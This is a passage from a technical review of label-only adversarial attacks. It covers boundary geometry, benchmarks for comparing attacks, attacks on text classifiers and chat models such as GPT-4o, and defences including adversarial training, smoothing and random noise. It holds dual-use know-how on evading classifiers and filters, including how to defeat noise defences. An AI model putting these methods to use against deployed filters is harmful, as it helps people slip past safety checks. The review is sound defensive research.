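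Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the effect to correlated normals, and later work looked for this correlation directly. One method is to stack the normals or perturbations for many images as rows of a matrix and compute its singular values. Each singular value measures how much of the rows is accounted for by one of a set of perpendicular patterns. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), the singular values fall quickly, so a few patterns account for most of the perturbations, but the values fell more slowly for an adversarially trained MNIST network. According to *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), which offers a theory of the effect, the strongest pattern in a network's gradients is by itself a very effective universal perturbation.

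Shared normals probably don't fully explain universal perturbations. If the boundary between two labels is flat and a vector v carries an image across it, −v moves the image away from it. So if normals pointed both ways along the shared patterns, one vector could fool only about half the images. If the boundary bent around the image, both v and −v would cross it. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports that universal perturbations lie along shared directions in which the boundary bends strongly this way (positive curvature), although the algorithm doesn't look for curvature. These directions are exceptions to the general tendency towards negative curvature. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) treats the curvature explanation as building on the earlier one about shared normals.

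### Boundaries follow the features a network uses

The shared patterns might come from the network's design or from the data. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) separated the two by altering the training data. They restricted DeepFool to narrow bands of spatial frequencies, from coarse to fine, and measured the distance to the boundary in each band.

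The first test of the method used artificial data with 100 dimensions, where the two classes differ along one direction and the rest is noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 when the search could use all the other directions, and 102 when it was limited to a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to the useful direction. The network had thus placed its boundary across the useful direction and was almost invariant to the others.

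On MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was close to the images along low-frequency directions and far from them along high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10 the distances were more even. When new networks were trained on MNIST and ImageNet images with low and high frequencies swapped, the pattern of distances largely reversed, so the architecture alone can't explain it.

Another experiment removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on the filtered images had a boundary much further from the images in high-frequency directions, and a few more epochs on filtered images had the same effect on a network already trained on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only about three percentage points. However, a network trained on ordinary images classified only 27.45% of the filtered images correctly. High frequencies evidently add little to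 accuracy on CIFAR-10, but an ordinary network relies on them heavily.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only where they find features that help to tell the classes apart. Their interventions are good evidence that data shape the boundary, but "only" is slightly too strong, because even the artificial network had a boundary at a finite distance in the useless directions. They chose DeepFool partly because they believed stronger attacks generally find very similar perturbations. Later measurements contradict this for some networks, but DeepFool's error could overturn the result only if it varied with frequency and that variation swapped when the data did. The pattern also explains why low-frequency probes save queries on ImageNet and suggests they should help less on CIFAR-10.

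### How training moves and flattens the boundary

Small changes to the training images can reshape the boundary in directions those changes don't touch. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbations consisted almost entirely of low frequencies, yet the boundary moved furthest in high-frequency directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the perturbations mask some features, so the network stops using them.

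Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training also makes boundaries flatter, both near test images and on the lines between them. The training method affected boundary distance and curvature far more than the architecture or the accuracy did. Adversarial training also made the wrong labels near most classes more varied, but made those near birds and ships less varied. The detailed curvature results come from the smaller of the two ResNets and 50 boundary points, so they are better evidence that boundaries become flatter than of how much flatter they become.

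CURE, a method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and three co-authors published in 2019, tries to get the same benefit by penalising curvature directly. For each training image it adds the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where ℓ is the loss, h a small step and z a direction based on the gradient's signs. The penalty is zero if the gradient doesn't change along z. They reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, which suggests that lower curvature is a cause of robustness and not just a side effect. But the penalty acts on the loss and not on the boundary itself. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the loss's curvature and leaves the boundary exactly where it was.

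Training also tends to push the boundary away from the training images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw this when they replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with DeepFool-perturbed copies and trained the network a little longer. The boundary moved much further away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation, but changed far less around 1,000 unmodified images.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and two colleagues used this difference in 2020 for label-only membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training set. The attacker runs a decision-based attack such as HopSkipJump on the record and guesses "member" if the measured distance to the boundary exceeds a threshold. This worked about as well as earlier methods that need the model's confidence scores, so hiding the scores gives little protection. The distances for members and non-members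 overlap, so some guesses will be wrong, and the method works best on models that fit their training data much better than new data. The attack doesn't need to find the true minimum distance, because overestimating all distances by the same factor leaves the records ranked in the same order.

### Competing explanations

Most explanations of why the boundary is so near start from one of these measurements. The dozens of perpendicular directions that Paiton and colleagues found around each image are evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' suspicion that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets, and so are universal perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the nearness to linearity, which fits the √d result well. But linearity can't be sufficient, since adversarial training makes boundaries both flatter and more distant. In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues suggested instead that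 classifiers are too inflexible for the difficulty of the task. But the same architecture can have a near or a distant boundary depending on how it was trained, so an inflexible architecture is at most part of the reason.

In 2016 Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed boundary tilting, the idea that small perturbations succeed because the boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the data. Suppose all the images of two classes lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a classifier computes f = x₁ + ax₂. Every value of a classifies them perfectly, but their distance to the boundary is 1/√(1 + a²), or about 0.1 for a = 10. The minimal perturbation then runs almost entirely along x₂, a direction in which the data never vary, so fitting the data does not constrain a. The dimpled manifold model of Adi Shamir and colleagues (2021) also assumes that the data vary in only some directions, with natural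 images lying close to a thin, curved sheet in the space of all images. Training first lays the boundary along the sheet, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each image ends up just on its correct side. In this model, the shortest way across the boundary is perpendicular to the sheet.

Both accounts predict that perturbations lie outside the directions in which images differ from one another. The LeNet measurements are consistent with this, since the subspace where the perturbations were concentrated contained less of the differences between images than expected by chance. The frequency measurements fit less well, because natural images vary least in high frequencies, so a tilted boundary should be nearest in those directions, but on ImageNet and MNIST the boundary is furthest away in them. The boundary could still be tilted among the low-frequency patterns.

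Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that perturbations contain real information, because networks use patterns that predict the label reliably but that people can't see and small changes can reverse. They perturbed each training image towards a randomly chosen label, gave it that label, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. This should hardly be possible in the two-point example of tilting, because the new network would learn mainly about x₂, which is zero for every ordinary image. The filtered CIFAR-10 experiment also supports their explanation, since the nearby boundary in the high frequencies disappeared along with the information there.

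Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with perturbations that fool a network but contain nothing useful for training a new one, so some adversarial examples are simply errors. Shamir and colleagues maintain that dimples can also explain the relabelling experiment. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of a typical minimal perturbation would help another network recognise the class. Measuring the distance to the boundary isn't enough to settle this, because a tilted boundary and one that follows a faint but useful feature can be equally close to the input.

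## Comparing attacks and counting the cost of queries

Once a decision-based attack has found its first boundary point, it always has an adversarial image, and further queries bring that image closer to the original. Its success rate is therefore a function s(ε, Q), the share of images whose perturbation is at most ε after Q queries. Papers rarely report s for all values of ε and Q, and the values they choose can determine which attack looks best.

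### Distances, success rates and query averages

The median distance is the perturbation size ε at which the success rate s(ε, Q) reaches one half for a fixed query budget Q. For example, HopSkipJump's median distance on ImageNet is 2.30 after 5,000 queries. Attacks can also be compared by the success rate itself, with both ε and Q fixed.

Other papers fix ε, stop each run as soon as the perturbation is small enough, and average the queries over the successful runs. This average can make an attack that fails more often look more efficient, because the images it fails on tend to be the ones that need the most queries. In the following invented example, two attacks try the same five images with a limit of 1,000 queries each.

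| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 100 | 150 |
| Image 2 | 200 | 250 |
| Image 3 | 400 | fails |
| Image 4 | 700 | fails |
| Image 5 | 900 | fails |
| Success rate | 100% | 40% |
| Average over successes | 460 | 200 |
| Average, failures counted as 1,000 | 460 | 680 |

Attack A is faster on every image, but B's average over successes is less than half of A's.

Published figures show the same effect. Mahmood and Rathbun list untargeted results for an Inception-v3 network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. HopSkipJump averaged 652 queries and succeeded on 23.7% of the images, while RayS averaged 748 queries and succeeded on 98.9%.

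*GuidedRay* reports success rates beside its query averages because the averages leave out failed attacks. In its targeted test on CIFAR-10, RayS averaged 1,664 queries and Bounce, a recent attack that estimates the boundary normal by sampling, averaged 2,568. But RayS succeeded on 38.9% of the images and Bounce on 69.5%. Counting each failure as 5,000 queries, the limit in that test, gives corrected averages of 3,702 for RayS and 3,310 for Bounce, which reverses their order. The paper also reports the area under the curve of success rate against queries, as a fraction of the largest possible area. This fraction makes the same correction, since it equals 1 minus the corrected average divided by the limit. For Bounce, the reported area and this formula both give 0.338.

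### Why figures from different papers rarely match

Even when two papers use the same measure, their figures often depend on choices that have little to do with the attack. In targeted tests, the target label matters a great deal. *GuidedRay* picks it at random, whereas *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* takes the next label on the list. ImageNet's list places many related classes side by side, including more than 100 breeds of dog, so the next label is probably an easier target than a random one.

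The limit on the perturbation may also vary with the network. The same paper counts an attack as successful if the ℓ2 distance is below √(0.001d). This limit is 12.3 for images of 224 by 224 pixels and 16.4 for the 299 by 299 images that Inception-v4 takes. Both limits correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 8 grey levels. A paper that used one fixed ℓ2 limit for all networks would get different success rates.

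Clipping causes smaller discrepancies in the reported distance. A step along a sign direction may be meant to raise every value by 0.05, but a value already at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02 before it reaches the maximum of 1. A program that calculates the ℓ2 distance from the intended change will therefore report a larger perturbation than one that compares the clipped image with the original.

Tuning is harder to check, and it may partly explain why the two published medians for CGBA in targeted attacks differ by more than a factor of three. AttackBench addresses many of these problems for gradient-based attacks by running them all under the same budget and rules, and decision-based attacks need a similar benchmark.

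### Independent comparisons

Mahmood and Rathbun collected published results for 20 black-box attacks without rerunning the attacks. They classify each success rate by which of three conditions it requires: a wrong label, a limit on queries and a limit on distance. The success rates for the seven decision-based attacks use five different combinations, and only those for QEBA and SurFree require all three conditions. In the survey's main example, two score-based attacks had reported success rates of 100% and 92.2%, but only the second had to keep its perturbations small, so these rates do not show which attack is stronger.

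They name RayS as the best untargeted ℓ∞ attack and SurFree as the best ℓ2 attack when queries are few. After 500 queries, SurFree succeeded on 90% of images, compared with 79% for GeoDA, 71% for QEBA and 56% for HopSkipJump. The figures comparing each of the two chosen attacks with its rivals come from the paper that introduced it, so these rankings are not independent evidence.

The survey also mixes up units. It lists ℓ2 limits of 30 for SurFree and 0.001 for QEBA, but QEBA's figure is a mean squared change per colour value. That corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of 12.3, so QEBA's limit is about 2.4 times smaller than SurFree's, not 30,000 times smaller.

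In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) reimplemented 29 query-based attacks in one program and tested them on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. They ran 630 evaluations of decision-based attacks, each of one attack on one model in one setting. The settings were targeted and untargeted attacks under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, with at most 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks.

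CISA, an attack that estimates gradients using a substitute model, had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in all four settings on an ImageNet ResNet-50. RayS did best among the attacks that search at random instead of estimating a gradient. Results improved steadily from 2017 to 2022, so at least some of the progress papers claim for this period was real.

The ranking barely changed when Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images. Results for single images varied much more, and some images were difficult for every attack, so a comparison on a few dozen images can depend heavily on which ones it includes. One weakness of the benchmark is that it ran most attacks under both norms, which puts attacks designed for only one norm at a disadvantage under the other.

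Zheng and colleagues attribute the difficulty of these images to their distance from the boundary. Part of their evidence is that the images lie far from any other region in plots of two-dimensional slices through the input space. This is weak evidence about the nearest boundary point, because a nearby boundary can run almost parallel to the slice. But the explanation is plausible, since an attack has less room for error when the minimal perturbation is close to ε.

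In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Suya, Suri and colleagues object that rankings often compare attackers with different resources. They sort attacks by the output the model returns, by whether the attacker can send queries while building the perturbation, and by the data and substitute models available. When they gave substitute models to an attack that had lost a published comparison, the ranking reversed. They also adapted score-based methods to services that return only the few highest scores. This produced the best attack so far for that setting, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. More information can't make the problem harder, so the available methods evidently don't use those scores well. Finally, they object that papers leave out the time an attack takes on the attacker's own computer, which matters most for attacks that use heavy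 local computation to reduce queries.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The attacks from 2025 and 2026 are too recent for these benchmarks, so the evidence on them comes mostly from their designers. The widest ℓ2 comparison is in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, which tests ARS-OPT and its variants against 13 earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives average ℓ2 distances after 10,000 queries. The ARS-OPT-S variant draws its random directions from a 9,408-dimensional subspace, and QEBA, CGBA-H and AHA also search in subspaces.

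| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin, untargeted | Swin, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.7 | 33.0 | 10.6 | 21.7 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.8 | 27.5 | 9.9 | 25.3 |
| AHA | 8.5 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 18.8 |
| CGBA-H | 4.1 | 20.0 | 7.8 | 17.2 |
| QEBA | 3.7 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 16.5 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.3 | 24.0 | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 3.9 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 3.1 | 17.2 | 3.2 | 12.2 |

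The subspace made a larger difference than momentum in most columns. Without the subspace, ARS-OPT did worse than QEBA, an attack from 2020, in every setting except targeted attacks on Swin. QEBA also slightly beat ARS-OPT-S in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4. Comparing a new attack only with HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT is therefore a weak test.

For the ℓ∞ norm, the main recent results are that DPAttack beat ADBA and RayS in untargeted attacks and GuidedRay beat its rivals in targeted ones, both in tests by the attacks' designers. *GuidedRay* also counts the queries a targeted attack needs to succeed on 20% of all images, a measure that an attack can't improve by failing on difficult images. On ImageNet, with a generous perturbation limit of 0.2, GuidedRay needed 641 queries and HopSkipJump, the fastest rival, needed 1,557. The rivals' order depended on the dataset. After 5,000 queries,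 Bounce was well ahead of HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 but behind it on ImageNet, where Bounce succeeded on 29.0% of images and HopSkipJump on 35.5%.

Each of these teams found its own attack to be the best overall. This is normal, because few people publish attacks that do worse than existing ones, but it calls for some caution. Neither the ARS-OPT comparison nor GuidedRay's includes CISA, which led the only independent rerun, so these results don't show whether the newer attacks would beat it. A comparison between CISA and PARS-OPT would also depend on which substitute models each could use.

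### What happens to an image before the classifier sees it

In nearly all these experiments, the attacker sends images of the size the network takes. A real service accepts images of many sizes, then shrinks, crops or compresses them before classifying them. In *Preprocessors Matter!* (2022), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found that a single such step made leading decision-based attacks up to seven times less effective.

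The loss arises because preprocessing removes many changes to a picture before they reach the classifier. If a service crops a 256 by 256 picture to its central 224 by 224 pixels, it discards 23% of the pixels. Noise in the margin adds to the measured perturbation but can't affect the label. Shrinking a picture can cause a far greater loss. A 1,024 by 1,024 picture has 21 times as many values as a 224 by 224 one, but the label depends on no more than 150,528 combinations of them. By the cosine formula for label averaging, an attack that randomly probes the large picture needs about 21 times as many queries for an equally accurate estimate of the normal.

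Sitawarin and colleagues also showed that attacks that account for the preprocessing do as well as attacks on the bare network, so the extra queries don't mean that the boundary is further away. An operator who tests a complete system with an off-the-shelf attack may overestimate its robustness. A query count measured on a bare network can also be lower than the number an attacker needs against the complete system if they don't know how it works.

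### When some queries cost more than others

A total count weights all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for the systems where evasion matters most, such as filters for malware or forbidden pictures. The operator may slow down or close an account when the filter flags a query, but queries classed as harmless go unnoticed. The attacker's original input is one that the filter flags, so every query that returns the original label is also flagged. Most of Boundary Attack's queries return that label.

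An attack that makes fewer queries can still have a higher weighted total when flagged queries count for more than unflagged ones. Suppose one attack makes 1,000 queries, half of them flagged, and another makes 3,000, of which 5% are flagged. If a flagged query counts as much as ten unflagged ones, the weighted total is 5,500 for the first attack and 4,350 for the second.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to send fewer flagged queries. This cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but the attacks often needed many more queries in total. Some such trade-off is unavoidable for attacks that learn from the boundary, because an attack that gets a full bit from each query will have about half of them flagged. If a flagged query costs ten times as much as an unflagged one, an attack gets the most information per unit of cost when about one query in six is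 flagged. By the same counting argument as before, this lowers the total cost by 30% and raises the number of queries by 55%. Debenedetti and colleagues leave finding attacks that are efficient by this standard as an open problem.

### Commercial services and CLIP

Tests on commercial services have been small, with five pictures shown for each Clarifai model and ten pairs of faces for Tencent's service. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that DPAttack outperforms earlier attacks on commercial services.

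The price of queries helps explain the small samples. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a test with 1,000 images and 10,000 queries each would cost $24,000. But small samples leave the success rate very uncertain. Even if an attack succeeds on all of ten randomly chosen images, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, or 55% with five images. The operator may also have changed the model since the test.

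Researchers can run CLIP on their own computers, which makes larger tests practical. The ARS-OPT experiments include untargeted attacks on a large version of CLIP, where an attack succeeds if the ℓ2 distance is below 12.3. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of the images and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. PARS-OPT reached 65.8% with a ResNet-50 as its substitute and 78.8% with both a ResNet-50 and a transformer. Sign-OPT's average distance was 35.7 on CLIP and 9.9 on Swin, so CLIP is much harder to attack with labels alone. The gap narrows considerably when the attacker has suitable substitutes, even though none of them is a CLIP model.

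### Text has no small steps

Words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by tiny amounts, so attacks on text classifiers can't bisect a line to find the boundary or estimate its normal in the usual way. Most replace words with synonyms, and they need other ways to measure the size of a change. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures: the share of words changed, the similarity of meaning according to a sentence encoder (a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers), the increase in grammatical errors, and perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the wording a low probability.

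Their attack, also called LBA, starts by replacing random words until the label changes. It then repeatedly proposes a different synonym for one of the changed words. Before sending a query, it scores the new text for quality and for whether changes at that position have often altered the label. It discards most low-scoring proposals, so much of the search runs on the attacker's own computer. After each success, it tries to restore original words.

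Guo and colleagues compared LBA with four earlier label-only attacks on BERT, a language model from 2018, using 500 texts from each of four datasets. The table gives results for the smallest of their three query budgets.

| Texts | Average length | Queries | Success rate, all five attacks | Words changed, LBA | Words changed, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, film reviews | 20 words | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
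| AG, news | 43 words | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Yelp, reviews | 152 words | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 215 words | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

All five attacks have the same success rate because they begin with the same random replacement, and an attack that gets past this stage has already succeeded. Success rates therefore can't be used to judge which of these attacks is better. On the IMDB reviews, LBA changed about nine words, while the next best attack changed about 30. With 150 queries on the short MR reviews, the difference was much smaller, at 12.1% against 14.4%.

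Averages over successful attacks are misleading here too. TextFooler, which uses the model's scores, changed only 3.1% of the words in the IMDB reviews, fewer than LBA, but it succeeded on just 40.3% of the reviews within 400 queries. Guo and colleagues leave it out of the comparison because of this low success rate.

They also attacked three chat models, using the smallest budgets. On the MR reviews, LBA succeeded on 96.6% of the texts against Vicuna, 89.6% against LLaMA 2 and 71.7% against GPT-4o. All three models are several generations old. The paper names a text-to-speech version of GPT-4o, so it is uncertain which model they tested.

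A small ℓ2 change to a photograph almost never alters what the photograph shows, but replacing three words in a 20-word review can reverse its meaning. To check this, Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to judge the sentiment of 50 altered reviews from each of two datasets. For LBA, the volunteers' answers matched the original label on 90.6% of the IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the MR reviews, and for the other attacks the MR figure was between 62.8% and 67.5%. Guo and colleagues do not report the volunteers' accuracy on unaltered reviews, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement. In the rest, the attack changed the review's meaning, and the classifier's new label was correct.

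## What defences do to boundary distance and to query counts

Most of the attacks compared so far were run on undefended networks. A defence can lower an attack's success rate either by moving the decision boundary away from the images or by making the boundary harder to find, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) ran three label-only attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 250 images, counting an attack as successful if the ℓ2 distance was at most 5. The noise defence adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value before the network classifies the image. The table gives success rates after 20,000 queries, with the average ℓ2 distance in brackets.

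| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 88.0% (2.4) | 99.6% (1.3) | 72.0% (4.1) |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 76.1% | 8.0% (88) | 32.4% (6.8) | 9.2% (24) |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 75.5% | 7.2% (88) | 8.4% (23) | 7.6% (33) |
| Adversarial training | 57.9% | 32.4% (20) | 36.0% (13.5) | 35.6% (13) |

Adversarial training moves the boundary a long way, while noise of 2.6 grey levels barely moves it. The noise still looks like the better defence, and it reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point.

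### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbed version of each image instead:

minimise, over the weights, the average of max loss(x + r, y) over ‖r‖ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label. The perturbed images that the training program computes for each batch approximate the inner maximum. With ten gradient steps per batch, training takes about eleven times as long. The objective pushes the boundary out to a distance of about ε in the chosen norm and gives no reason to push it further.

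HopSkipJump's average distance was about ten times as large on the adversarially trained network as on the undefended one. In the SuperDeepFool experiments, which used gradients and a different pair of ResNet-50s, the median distance rose about ninefold. Because the results with and without gradients are so similar, adversarial training probably did move the boundary.

The success rates in the table understate the effect. Byun and colleagues apparently chose images that the undefended network labelled correctly. Based on the two networks' accuracies, the adversarially trained network can classify at most 76% of such images correctly, so about a quarter or more of the images counted as successes before the attack began.

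Adversarial training also changed which attack did best. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's average distance was smaller than GeoDA's on the undefended network (4.4 against 6.4) but larger on the adversarially trained one (21.0 against 14.5). GeoDA relies on a flat boundary, so this result fits the finding that adversarial training flattens boundaries.

Adversarial training also hinders newer attacks. After 500 queries, DPAttack's success rate was about 50% on an adversarially trained network, little more than half its rate on an ordinary one. Perhaps it was still that high because the limit of 13 grey levels is more than the usual training budget.

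### Randomised smoothing proves a minimum distance

No attack can prove that an adversarially trained network has no closer boundary point. Randomised smoothing does give a proof, for a modified classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most frequent label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if a noisy copy gets this label with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then no change with an ℓ2 norm below

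R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32.

The formula is exact when the network's boundary is flat. If that boundary is at distance D from the input, a noisy copy stays on the original side with probability Φ(D/σ), so R equals D. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, because no other region with the same p can bring the smoothed boundary closer.

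The program has to estimate p from a sample, which limits how large an R it can prove. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p could be as low as 0.99993 at a confidence level of 99.9%, so with σ = 0.25 the program can't prove an R above 0.95.

With smoothing, the network must learn to classify very noisy images, since a σ of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, and each prediction takes many passes through the network. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 distance of 0.32 is about three times the median distance that the best gradient-based attacks find on ordinary networks. But if every colour value may change by the same amount, 0.32 guarantees the label only for changes of up to 0.2 of a grey level. The guarantee holds against every attack, including future ones.

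### Gradient masking and how label-only attacks reveal it

Gradient masking means that a defence makes gradients useless to an attack without moving the boundary further away. For example, multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 100 leaves the boundary in place, because tied labels remain tied. But if the correct label led by 4, it now leads by 400, and its softmax probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this difference to zero, which makes the gradient of the loss zero too. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the image unchanged, so the network appears perfectly robust.

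A defence that leaves the labels unchanged doesn't affect a decision-based attack, which an attacker with the weights can also run. So if a label-only attack finds clearly smaller perturbations than a gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack has overestimated the model's robustness. If both attacks fail, the boundary may be far away, or the defence may obstruct both.

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against three MNIST defences, limiting perturbations to 0.3 (77 grey levels) in ℓ∞ distance and 3 in ℓ2 distance. The first defence was defensive distillation, which makes gradients nearly vanish. HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of images within the ℓ∞ limit after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000. Within the ℓ2 limit, it succeeded on 91% after 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's attack. Gradient masking had little effect on the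 number of queries HopSkipJump needed.

The second defence, region-based classification, labels random points in a small cube around the image and takes a majority vote. HopSkipJump succeeded on 82% of images for ℓ∞ and 93% for ℓ2 after 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it matched a white-box attack designed for this kind of defence. The random votes made labels near the boundary unreliable, so Chen and colleagues had to stop the bisection earlier, at a tolerance of 0.01, to keep the attack stable.

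Adversarial training resisted attack far better. After 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump had succeeded on only 11.0% of images within the ℓ∞ limit. The basic iterative method, which repeats small fast gradient sign steps, succeeded on 7.4%. This gradient-based method therefore missed some adversarial images, but HopSkipJump's result was close to the best white-box results of the time, so most of the measured robustness was probably real.

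Chen and colleagues also tried a lower cut-off for the random forest that first converts each MNIST pixel to 0 or 1, and this greatly reduced the boundary distance. A black pixel has to rise by 0.5 to cross a cut-off of 0.5, so an ℓ2 budget of 3 can switch 36 black pixels to white. With a cut-off of 0.1, the same budget could switch 900, more than the image contains. At the lower cut-off, about 96% of HopSkipJump's adversarial images were within 3 of the original after only 1,000 queries. At the higher one, it took 25,000 queries to reach 99%. The higher cut-off therefore increased the distance with only a small loss of ordinary accuracy, from 96% to 94.5%.

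### Random answers

Suppose a service flips each answer φ with probability p. The expected answer is then (1 − p)φ − pφ = (1 − 2p)φ. In HopSkipJump's average, the component along the boundary normal shrinks by the factor 1 − 2p, while the sideways components, which were random already, stay just as long. The cosine between the estimate and the normal shrinks by almost the same factor. It also grows with the square root of the number of probes, so restoring it takes

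1 / (1 − 2p)²

times as many queries. Flipping 5% of the answers costs the attacker 23% more probes, flipping 25% costs four times as many, and flipping 45% costs 100 times as many. Ordinary users would suffer too, since a service that flips 25% of its answers is wrong at least that often on images it would otherwise label correctly.

HopSkipJump performs much worse than the formula suggests, because a single wrong answer can send the bisection into the wrong half of the line. The bisection takes about 15 queries on MNIST, so if 5% of answers are wrong, there is a 54% chance of at least one error. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) found that HopSkipJump's median distance on MNIST was almost four times as large with 5% of labels flipped, and six times as large with 10%. Making each query three times and taking the majority answer brought the distance nearly back to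 its noise-free value at 5%, but at 10% it was still about double. With 10% of labels flipped, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, so more than a third of bisections still contain an error.

The PopSkipJump attack replaces HopSkipJump's bisection with a statistical search. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line, with unknown position, steepness and noise level. It places each query where the answer should give the most information about all three. The search stops when further queries would save at most an equal number of probes. PopSkipJump then calculates how many probes it needs for a gradient estimate as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be without noise. On the MNIST network, its median distance was the same with 0%, 5% and 10% of labels flipped.

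Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested several randomised defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including Gaussian input noise, random cropping, and dropout, which switches off random units in the network. After the same number of iterations, PopSkipJump's distances were about as small as HopSkipJump's on the undefended network. They conclude that these defences offer almost no extra robustness to decision-based attacks. This holds for distance, but PopSkipJump sometimes needed a million queries at high noise levels. The distances also make the attack look slightly better than it is, because they used the network's true probabilities to move each result onto the boundary before measuring it.

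### Why a little noise has such a large effect

Byun and colleagues argue for defending with noise small enough that it hardly affects ordinary users. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, noise with σ = 0.01 lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 90.6%, and σ = 0.02 lowered it to 87.6%. Accuracy changes little because random noise runs mostly parallel to the boundary and moves an input only about σ perpendicular to it.

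HopSkipJump's probes are much smaller than the noise. At a distance of 1 on CIFAR-10, a typical probe moves the image by only 0.000006 along the normal, compared with 0.01 for the noise, so the defender's noise decides nearly every answer. If a probe typically moves s along the normal of a flat boundary, the noise multiplies the number of probes needed by

1 + (σ/s)²

which comes to about 3 million here. PopSkipJump's probes are 1,700 times as long. They move the image by about 0.01 along the normal, and the noise then only doubles the number needed. PopSkipJump shortens its probes in proportion to the distance, however, so at a distance of 0.1 the factor rises to 101. In tests without noise, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that much longer probes hardly affected HopSkipJump's results, which suggests that curvature is not a serious obstacle at these lengths.

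Byun and colleagues tried to defeat their own defence by having HopSkipJump send each query several times and take the majority label. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.01 and an ℓ2 limit of 1, the attack without repetition succeeded on 22.7% of images after 10,000 queries, compared with 89.2% when there was no defence. Sending each query five times within the same total lowered the rate to 18.2%. But with 200,000 queries in total, sending each one 20 times raised the rate to 46.6%, compared with 31.0% without repetition. They stress that repetition is inefficient, which is fair for an attacker limited to few queries. But the success rate was still rising, and PopSkipJump, published a few months later, uses repeated queries far more efficiently.

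In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the network's hidden layers instead. They tested both kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 against SignFlip, a label-only attack that flips random signs in an ℓ∞ perturbation. The table shows ordinary accuracy, followed by accuracy under attack.

| Defence | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
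|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% / 20.5% | 96.3% / 6.4% |
| Noise on the input | 93.5% / 85.5% | 93.4% / 86.0% |
| Noise on hidden layers | 92.1% / 82.5% | 93.5% / 76.5% |

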